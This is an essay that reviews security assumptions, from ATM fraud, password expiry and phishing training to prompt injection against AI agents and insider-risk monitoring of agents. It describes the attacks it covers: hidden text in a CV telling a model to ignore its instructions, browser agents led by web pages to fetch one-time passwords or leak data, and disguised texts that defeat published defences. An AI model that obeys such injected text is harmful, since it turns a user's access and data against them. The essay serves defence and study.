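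The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not have tracked fraud properly. In June 1992 the minister responsible for bank regulation said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. During the litigation the estimate rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Each revision moved closer to Anderson's own guess of one in 10,000, which is 150 times the minister's figure. Heguessed higher because branches turned complainants away and many people never notice a single wrong debit. At his rate, someone who uses a machine every week for 50 years makes 2,600 withdrawals and has roughly a one in four chance of at least one error.

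In the United States, after a court took a customer's word over that of the bank's experts, regulators made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was lying. False claims cost the average bank an estimated $15,000 a year, and the rule encouraged better security, including cameras. In Britain customers bore the losses, so banks had little reason to find out what caused them.

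*Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) reports that the British case grew to 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million. *ATM Fraud and British Banks* (Schneier, 2005) noted that the story had only just become public, more than a decade after the events. Anderson compared banking with aviation, where experts from several organisations investigate each crash and pilots learn the results. If an analyst had asked a British bank in 1990 for evidence that its assumptions held, the bank would have shown a clean record, because it had rejected the complaints.

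### Changing a password and keeping most of it

Forced password changes made more sense when organisations adopted them. Cracking a password could then take months, so a monthly change might beat the attacker. A change could also shut out an intruder who had obtained a password unnoticed, but only if the old password was little help in finding the new one. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) points out that password rules grew out of past security concerns, and reviews research that questions whether they stop real attacks.

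In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested that assumption on real accounts. The University of North Carolina made its members choose a new password every three months, with at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character. The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts, in the order each owner had used them. They cracked as many as they could and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they had recovered a password that the owner later replaced.

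The researchers then wrote a program that takes an old password and tries small edits, such as replacing the first "1" with a "2", doubling an exclamation mark or capitalising a letter. One version had 534 edits and applied up to three in a row, which gives 534 + 534² + 534³, or about 153 million, possible sequences. An attacker would want to try the most productive sequences first. No known method finds the best order efficiently in general, but always choosing the sequence that cracks the most remaining accounts comes fairly close. For up to three edits, the researchers proved that a search built on this rule needs on average at most 12 times as many tries as the best order would. They worked out the order from four-fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every fifth.

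The program found the later password in 41 per cent of accounts, taking under three seconds on average for each one it broke. This attack requires unlimited guesses, which an attacker has when, for example, he holds a file encrypted with the new password. Login pages usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but the 50 most productive edits, used one at a time, still broke 17 per cent of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. Among people who had already edited an old password in this way, the unlimited attack broke 63 per cent of accounts.

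The 41 per cent may be somewhat high for users in general, because the researchers had to leave out accounts whose passwords they could not crack in the first place. If the program had failed on every excluded account, its success rate over all 10,374 accounts would still be about 31 per cent. The study also had no comparison group of people who could keep their passwords, so it cannot show whether forced changes lead people to choose weaker ones.

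Stronger passwords did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into fifths by estimated password strength, the program broke 54 per cent of the weakest fifth and only 22 per cent of the next, but 40 per cent of the strongest. They suggest that people who worked hard to invent a good password may not want to invent another three months later.

The program failed to guess more than half of the new passwords, so a forced change stops some intruders. The claim that forced changes stop intruders in general was "never valid", and an ordinary search on a processor from before 2010 was enough to refute it.

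NIST opposed the rule for much the same reason in its answers to questions about the previous edition of its guideline. People alter an old password in common ways and attackers can apply the same alterations, so the change creates "a false sense of security". That edition advised organisations not to require regular changes. The current one, NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management* (SP 800-63B-4), covers logins to government systems and prohibits them from requiring regular changes, but still requires a change when there is evidence that someone has obtained the password. NIST's *Change Log* adds that passwords used without a second safeguard must now be longer. Zhang and colleagues had similarly proposed replacing forced changes with a requirement for much stronger passwords.

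The rule that passwords should be changed frequently has persisted even though the evidence no longer supports it. Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, then at the Federal Trade Commission, asked her colleagues why the agency was advising the public to change passwords frequently. They replied that it must be good advice because the agency's own staff changed their passwords every 60 days. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended the practice.

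### Nineteen thousand employees and ten fraudulent emails

Phishing training had much better support at first. People who took it scored higher on quizzes and picked out more fraudulent messages in laboratory exercises. Several workplace studies also found that employees clicked on fewer simulated phishing emails as training went on.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, using ten stock templates from a security company's library. It divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, those who clicked on a link saw training material, which was either a fixed page or a set of questions, and either general or about the email that had fooled them. In the fifth, they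 saw only an error page.

Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups clicked about 12 per cent of the time and the untrained group about 14 per cent, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier clicks, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to about 14 per cent. The effect is real but small, and an attacker often needs only one click. At these rates, in an office of 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one person clicks is 95 per cent without training and 92 per cent with it.

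The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a request to reset an Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the centre's mandatory annual general security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

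This variation between emails may explain some of the earlier, more favourable results. If an organisation sends a persuasive email in January and a feeble one in June, clicks will fall whether or not anyone has learned anything. Without an untrained group, researchers cannot tell whether training contributed to the fall. However, one study of 19,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues cite, used a statistical model to allow for differences between emails and still found that training helped, though it did not randomly assign employees to training. Earlier randomised trials in workplaces found small benefits, no benefit or, in one case, more clicks among trained staff.

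Attention is probably the other part of the explanation. Volunteers in a laboratory may study the material for 15 minutes, but at UC San Diego Health more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of all sessions. Those who finished a question-and-answer session were 19 per cent less likely to click on a phishing link later than those who received one and did not finish. The questions may have taught them something, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish their training and to read their email carefully.

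The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks, which are less serious than typing in a password. It did not measure whether trained staff report suspicious emails sooner, which could help the organisation even if some colleagues still click. The untrained group may also have learned something from the error page.

Defenders of phishing training reply that somebody has to deal with what the filters miss. *Out Phishing* (2025), an article in HealthTech, a magazine run by a technology vendor, gives the example of UC San Diego Health itself, where Scott Currie heads information security. The centre receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at the gateway. According to the article, even a 99.9 per cent success rate could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails, which employees would have to recognise.

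That is a good argument for having another defence behind the filter, but it does not show that training is an adequate one. If those 15,000 emails were as persuasive as the simulated ones, untrained staff would click on about 2,100 a month and trained staff on about 1,800. Preventing 300 clicks may be worth the money, but a threat model that relies on trained staff to stop phishing would still be wrong 1,800 times. That assumption was therefore "never valid", although a good test supports the more modest claim that training reduces clicks.

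### What AI-written phishing adds

An ordinary phishing email goes to thousands of people in the same form. In spear phishing, the attacker first finds out about a particular person and writes to suit. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that uses a language model to do both. It gathered information about each target, drew up a profile and wrote the message. They compared four kinds of email on 101 participants:

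| Kind of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails (control group) | 12% |
| Emails by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI emails | 54% |
| AI emails with a person helping | 56% |

If the groups were of equal size, each had about 25 people, and the true rate behind a result of 54 per cent could be between roughly 34 and 74 per cent. The claim that AI matched the experts is therefore tentative. The experiment used models from 2024, which newer ones have overtaken, so its figures are a historical baseline. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) evaluates the personalised pretexts that language models write for spear phishing.

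Human experts produced the same jump from 12 to 54 per cent as the AI tool, so the jump measures the advantage of a skilful, targeted email over an arbitrary one. The AI tool changed how much human work such an email takes.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose a fraudster attacks a company with 1,000 employees and has time to research only 20 of them. He sends those 20 a personal email and everyone else an ordinary one. At the rates in the experiment, he gets 20 × 0.54 + 980 × 0.12, or about 128 clicks. With an automated tool, he could send all 1,000 a personal email and get 540 clicks. About 412 of those are due to AI, and the other 128 would have happened anyway. The real numbers would differ, because 101 participants are a poor guide to a company's staff and the fraudster could have hired people to write more personal emails without AI.

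How much the difference matters depends on what the company has to prevent. If a single stolen password lets the fraudster do all the damage he wants, 128 clicks were already far too many, but if each click means another account to lock and investigate, the AI tool has quadrupled the company's work.

The calculation also shows that two assumptions need different verdicts. The assumption that employees will recognise a skilful fraud was "never valid". The assumption that only a few people, such as directors and finance staff, will receive a carefully researched fraud may well have been true when each one took an expert hours to prepare. It is "no longer valid" if attackers have tools like the one in the experiment, so a company that gives extra protection only to its directors should reconsider.

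### Logins that work even when the fraud succeeds

A company that blamed AI for all 540 clicks might buy software that detects machine-written text, or add a lesson on AI to its annual course. Even perfect detection would leave it with the 128 clicks it had before. A more useful fix is to change the login so that its security no longer depends on a tired person noticing a false web address.

A hardware security key does this. It is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or holds against a phone, and in the common design it works as follows:

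1. When the employee registers the device with a website, it creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's address. The site receives the public key, and the private key stays in the device.
2. At each login the site sends a fresh random number.
3. The browser passes the number to the device, together with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The device signs this information with the private key for that address, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

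Suppose a convincing email takes the employee to a copy of the login page at an address that differs by one letter. The device has no key for that address, so it produces nothing the thief could use at the real site, even if the employee is completely deceived. Lowe's repair of the Needham–Schroeder protocol used a similar idea by giving Alice a name to check. Here the browser and the device compare the addresses every time.

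Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may do better to spend it on technical measures of this kind than on training. They name hardware-based multi-factor login and password managers that fill in a password only at the correct address. HR Dive, a trade publication, described the first much more loosely as "two-factor authentication for hardware and applications". Many two-factor systems send the user a six-digit code, and someone who has typed a password into a false page will probably type the code there too. The thief then has perhaps half a minute to enter the code at the real site, which is long enough for a program. A password manager protects better than a code, although a determined employee can still copy the password out by hand.

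Ho and colleagues say that these measures protect against certain classes of phishing and have problems of their own in daily use. A security key does not protect against a harmful program that an employee downloads. Nor does it stop an email that persuades a payments clerk to change a supplier's account number, because the clerk logs in correctly and then makes the change herself. Preventing that fraud requires a different control, such as payment software that holds all transfers to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

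People also lose security keys, and somebody has to decide when to replace them. If the help desk issues a new key to any caller who sounds upset enough, a thief can get one by calling. Anderson wanted certification to test whether people with the expected level of skill could operate the equipment. The office could test its help desk in a similar way by having a stranger call, claim to be a clerk who left her key on a train, and ask for another.

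## Web security and the line between data and instructions

A security key checks web addresses so that people don't have to. Web developers had already moved decisions from people to software to stop two older attacks. Parameterised queries stop strangers from sending commands to a database through a form, and the same-origin policy stops one website's code from reading another site's data. Both defences rest on assumptions about what happens when a program or a person reads text, and those assumptions need checking again when a language model reads it.

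### A form that accepts commands

Suppose the payments office has a web page where a supplier can look up an invoice by typing its number. Behind the page, a program turns the number into a request in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. A careless programmer builds the request by pasting whatever the supplier typed between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '1047'`

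A dishonest supplier types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a number, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The supplier's quotation mark closes the value early, so the database reads the rest of the input as part of the request. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every invoice, and the supplier sees them all. This attack is called SQL injection. With other inputs, an attacker may be able to change or delete records.

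A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the request and the value separately. The program first sends `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?`. After the database has worked out the structure of the request, the program sends what the supplier typed. The database looks for an invoice whose number is literally `x' OR '1'='1`, and finds none. The programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous inputs, and an attacker gains nothing by rewording the input.

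Developers took a long time to adopt parameterised queries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. Where developers use parameterised queries, the assumption that a database never runs a user's value as a command is "still valid", and AI does not weaken it.

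Developers also tend to assume that they wrote the command themselves. That assumption is "no longer valid" for an AI agent that answers questions such as which product sold best, because the agent writes its own SQL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an instruction hidden in the question, or in a database record, may lead such an agent to extract or alter data. A placeholder does not help when the attacker has influenced the part of the query that developers used to write. The office would do better to restrict what the agent's database account can reach.

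### A CV with hidden text

David C's main example is a recruiting tool. The developer instructs a language model to assess whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, then adds the candidate's CV. One candidate's CV includes hidden text, perhaps white on a white background, that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

The model receives the developer's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. No step in this process corresponds to the placeholder in a parameterised query. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends and train the model to give the marked text less authority, but this only makes the model less likely to follow the candidate's instruction.

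A human recruiter who found the hidden text would probably reject the candidate. The assumption that whoever reads a CV will not follow instructions in it is "no longer valid" when an AI system does the reading, for the same reason as with invoices.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. He thinks there may never be one for prompt injection, so organisations should treat it as a permanent risk, limit the damage it can do, and be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

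In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) place prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection. They say that developers beat the older attacks by changing the structure of their programs, after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed. They agree with David C that commands and data cannot currently be separated inside a language model, because natural language has no grammar that distinguishes them. They and David C therefore recommend using ordinary software outside the model to limit what it can do.

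David C's point that a model only predicts tokens shows that it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but not that training could never produce a reliable one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and leaves open whether it is possible ("if attainable"). For now, the main evidence against relying on the model to maintain the separation comes from experiments in which researchers attacked it.

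### The compiler that overwrote the bills

David C proposes the "confused deputy" as a better comparison. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. According to *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, an online summary of the paper, the compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills with its debugging output.

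Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for his own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

A programmer can fix a compiler in this way because its customers can influence it only through a few inputs, such as a file name. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because any text a model reads may redirect it, and nobody can list all the wordings that would. He advises developers to assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. NCC Group gives similar advice.

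Under this rule, an agent in the payments office that has read a supplier's invoice would lose the right to approve transfers, because the supplier has no such right. It could still extract the amount and account number for someone else to approve, but it could no longer replace the second clerk.

The assumption that a privileged program acts only for the people it is meant to serve was "never valid". Hardy's customer showed this long before anyone gave tools to a language model. AI has made the attack available to anyone who can write a sentence that the model will read.

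### When the browser's user is an agent

People are often logged in to several websites at once. If code on any page could read data from any other, a gaming site could read a visitor's bank balance. The same-origin policy prevents this by stopping code from one origin from reading data from another. A browser identifies a page's origin by the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in its address, so `http://www.example.com` and `https://www.example.com` are different origins.

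The policy does not restrict the user, who may copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into a form on another site. Browser designers could allow this because a person has to copy the data each time and presumably means to.

AI browsers contain an agent that reads pages and acts on them using the user's logins. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration against Perplexity's Comet by the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser. The team hid instructions in web pages where users would not see them. When a user asked Comet to summarise such a page, Comet followed the instructions, which included fetching one-time passwords from the user's email and opening banking sites. The agent carried out these steps as if the user had requested them, so no code from the malicious page had read another site's data.

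Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often this happens in five AI browsers. In a typical run, the user asks the agent to do something with private data on one page, such as an airline booking, and that data stays in the agent's history. The user then asks the agent to do something harmless on a second site, such as replying to a comment, but the comment contains an instruction to post the private data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data.

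OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Where the attacker controlled an entire online form, it did so in 29 of 30. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, leaked the data in 3 to 100 per cent of runs with the same underlying model, depending on which two sites were involved. These rates apply to users who visit a booby-trapped page soon after handling private data, and most of the pages were imitations, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would lose data in a week.

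BrowserOS also leaked data without any attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded a page with private data inside a page from another site, as websites often do with maps and payment forms. They asked the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box, and it copied the private data into the box every time. When the two pages were separate and neither contained a malicious instruction, the researchers saw no leaks.

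Their remedy, SOPGuard, extends the old policy to the agent:

1. When the agent reads data, the browser labels it with the origin of the page.
2. When the agent produces text from labelled data, the browser copies the labels to the new text.
3. Before the agent writes anything to a page, the browser compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If they differ, the browser stops and asks the user for permission.

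In tests with SOPGuard, BrowserOS leaked nothing and took 2 to 6 per cent longer. But the last step returns the decision to the user, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

The same-origin policy rests on at least three assumptions. The first, that code from one site cannot read another's data, is still valid because browsers enforce it as before. The second, that a person carries out each transfer between sites, is no longer valid once an agent can do it. The third, that people transfer data only where they should, was never valid, because employees were typing their passwords into fake login pages long before AI browsers existed.

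### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Many developers hope to avoid these changes by making the model resist injected instructions. Several published defences appeared to achieve this, since the attacks their designers tried almost never succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would benefit if such defences held.

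Each automated attack repeatedly proposed a batch of texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to improve the next batch. One version made calculations on the model's internal values, another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising texts. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

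Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The other ten mainly target prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra wording around the untrusted text | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95% of attacks succeeded; RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign: 96%; Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested |
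| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker is assumed not to know | MELON: 95% if the attacker knows the design, 76% if not; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which planted text is meant to divert an agent, the attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences and 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign.

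Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One said that a new company policy required the agent to delete a certain file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. Another got past MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read, and raises an alarm if the agent still tries to take the same actions. The attacker added that automated systems should ignore the instructions if they were summarising the text.

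Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power, and told some of them how confident the detector was after each attempt. The experiment therefore shows that these defences can be broken, but not how hard that would be for a criminal. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. On a subset of the tests, the best automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

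It was "never valid" to assume that a defence will stop an adaptive attacker because it stops a published list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had repeatedly used adaptive attacks to break defences for image-recognition systems since at least 2017.

Repeated attempts are a separate problem. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced. Attackers succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten, and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate would have been about 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with 100. The actual rate was close to this for ten attempts but much lower for 100, so some situations probably resisted attack far better than others. An office could not safely assume that its own situation was one of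 the more resistant ones.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks were no longer a useful test by mid-2025, and that by autumn 2026 even human attackers might be running out of attacks that work, especially against Google's Gemini models. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants found no successful attack for some combinations of model and harmful behaviour, although the organisers collected 2,679 successful attacks for a benchmark.

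Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger automated attacker, which reliably beat models that had seemed robust. They gave it random, harmless actions as goals, to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source when nothing about the request looks suspicious. A model that fails this test might still refuse to send money to a stranger. But the payments agent's job is to send money, so a fraudulent transfer might not look suspicious to it either.

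### Letting ordinary software make the decision

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that checking a model's output with ordinary program code may be a sounder defence than relying on the model to protect itself. In its experiment, an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model eventually failed. The one that held used code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three can't be used to put an upper bound on its failure rate, because the attempts came from one attacker and were not independent. The result also may not carry over to tasks such as judging whether a payment is legitimate, which is harder than guarding a known secret.

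Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to agents more generally. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to do this, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody anticipated fail |
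| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | The text can change the contents of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees the untrusted text; a model without tools reads it | The second model can return false information |
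| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads untrusted text, and ordinary software runs it | The text can change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Instructions in the retrieved data can still reach the model |

For the recruiting tool, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce or the dual LLM pattern. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model would read each CV and return only a score. An applicant could still use hidden text to get an undeserved interview, but couldn't lower a rival's score or make the tool email the other CVs to someone. The employer would need a person to read the highest-scoring CVs.

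The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. If a clerk asked it to pay today's invoice from a certain supplier, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
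2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the details, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the invoice but has no tools.
3. The software stores the details under labels that record where they came from and who may see them. The privileged model never sees the details themselves.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against the office's rules. One rule might be that an account number taken from an invoice must match the supplier's record.

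An instruction in the invoice to email the supplier list to a stranger would have no effect, because the program has no step that sends email. But only a rule like the one in step 4 would stop a false account number.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, so it costs more to run. A loss of seven percentage points is small for such protection, but it may be larger on other tasks because AgentDojo's suit CaMeL unusually well.

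Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting. In real work, much of the text an agent reads during a task contains legitimate instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks of this kind and tested ten defences on them. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness, while several more permissive ones let too many attacks through. A payments office may be one of the easier places to use CaMeL, since most invoices need the same few steps.

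*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found another limit by connecting three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get job applicants' details from a database agent, then have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent trusted everything in that request and added a step that sent the email to the outside address.

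The coordinator pasted untrusted text into a command, which is the same mistake that allows SQL injection. The researchers' repair resembles a parameterised query, because the agents send instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had it separately, and 0.0 per cent with the repair. The 0.2 per cent is an average over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knew of the flaw would choose attacks that exploit it. The researchers left CaMeL's optional rules about data switched off, so they tested only its protection of the sequence of steps.

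David C's warning about the comparison with SQL therefore applies more to the model than to the software around it. Developers can keep data out of an agent's plan much as they keep it out of a database query, but they have no such method inside the model that reads the data.

Researchers have not yet shown that systems like CaMeL withstand adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues observe that these systems have been tested mostly on fixed attacks, the method that had made the 12 earlier defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each use of a tool against rules that grant only the access a task needs. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used one small model and one handwritten attack.

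### Injections on public web pages

To find out what prompt injections people are attempting outside the laboratory, Google (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then sorted the results, and people checked them.

Most of the results were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to get a business recommended over its competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments.

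The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend. Google published no totals, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

The search would probably have missed the most dangerous injections. It started from well-known phrases, but the note about a new company policy fooled a detector in Nasr and colleagues' study without using any of them. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, where an attacker would send a forged invoice.

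An office that assumes attackers won't bother with prompt injection is therefore relying on something "not established". As with cash machines, organised criminals may not have started yet. The office could at least check for hidden text, which an honest supplier has little reason to include, by comparing the text that software extracts from each invoice with what a person sees on the page.

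## Insider-risk programmes applied to AI agents

An office that checks invoices for hidden text is guarding against strangers who try to steer its AI agent. The agent could also misuse its access on its own, because of a flaw in its training or a conflict in its instructions. Employers have long had similar worries about staff, and some run insider-risk programmes. An insider is a person, or by extension an AI agent, that can cause harm through legitimate access. Several researchers want to extend these programmes to agents. That is a good idea only if the programmes work for people and agents resemble people in the ways the programmes depend on.

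### Vetting, monitoring and deterrence

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders in detail. Paul Martin once headed the British government agency that advises on protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

Defences against human insiders include measures an employer takes before trusting someone, measures it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Before hiring, an employer checks the applicant's identity, criminal record, education and work history. It may also look for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups. After hiring, it uses software to look for unusual activity on its computers and gives staff a confidential way to report a colleague who is behaving oddly. Many employers also try to deter insiders by convincing them that they would probably be caught.

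Most known insiders became harmful only after they joined, so even perfect vetting would miss them. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for people and AI systems alike. Their shorter commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, adds that many personnel security practices have "little solid basis in evidence". Practitioners still have no reliable warning signs to look for. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour.

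### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph is one vetting method that does have a large research literature. It records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions, and some American agencies use it to screen staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which an employer tests 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council thought real tests would be less accurate.

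| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the strict setting, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of the loyal employees. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is therefore

(0.8 × 10) / (0.8 × 10 + 0.16 × 9,990) = 8 / 1,606

or about 0.5 per cent. The employer would have to suspect about 200 innocent people for each spy it found. The lenient setting lowers this to about 20, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs.

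The problem is mainly that spies are rare. If the police gave the same strict test to 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, about 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent people would fail, so 83 per cent of those who failed would be guilty. Among employees, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent for even half of those who failed the test to be spies.

The Council points out that doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but usually have a more accurate test for those who come up positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, that department's programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but a person who fails is more likely to be a spy only if spies are more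 common in the smaller group.

The National Research Council says the same arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy. It does not apply to factual checks, such as whether an applicant has the degree he claims. But the assumption that a character test can identify the rare serious insider was "never valid".

Ten thousand agents running copies of one model are more like one job applicant than 10,000, because they share the same training. An office can test the model on thousands of trial invoices before putting it to work, and Martin and Mercer note that language models are "endlessly patient" with tests. It is harder to tell whether the model will behave at work as it did in the trials.

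The rarity of harmful events is again a problem when the office monitors the agent. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 transfers, ten of them harmful, and an alarm is exactly as accurate as the strict polygraph. The alarm flags 1,606 transfers, only eight of which are harmful. But a clerk can check a flagged transfer by phoning the supplier, a follow-up test that the polygraph lacks. This requires many calls, but a false alarm only delays a payment, while a failed polygraph can end a career. Monitoring is therefore more promising for judging single actions than for judging loyalty.

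### Intention, access and the other traits

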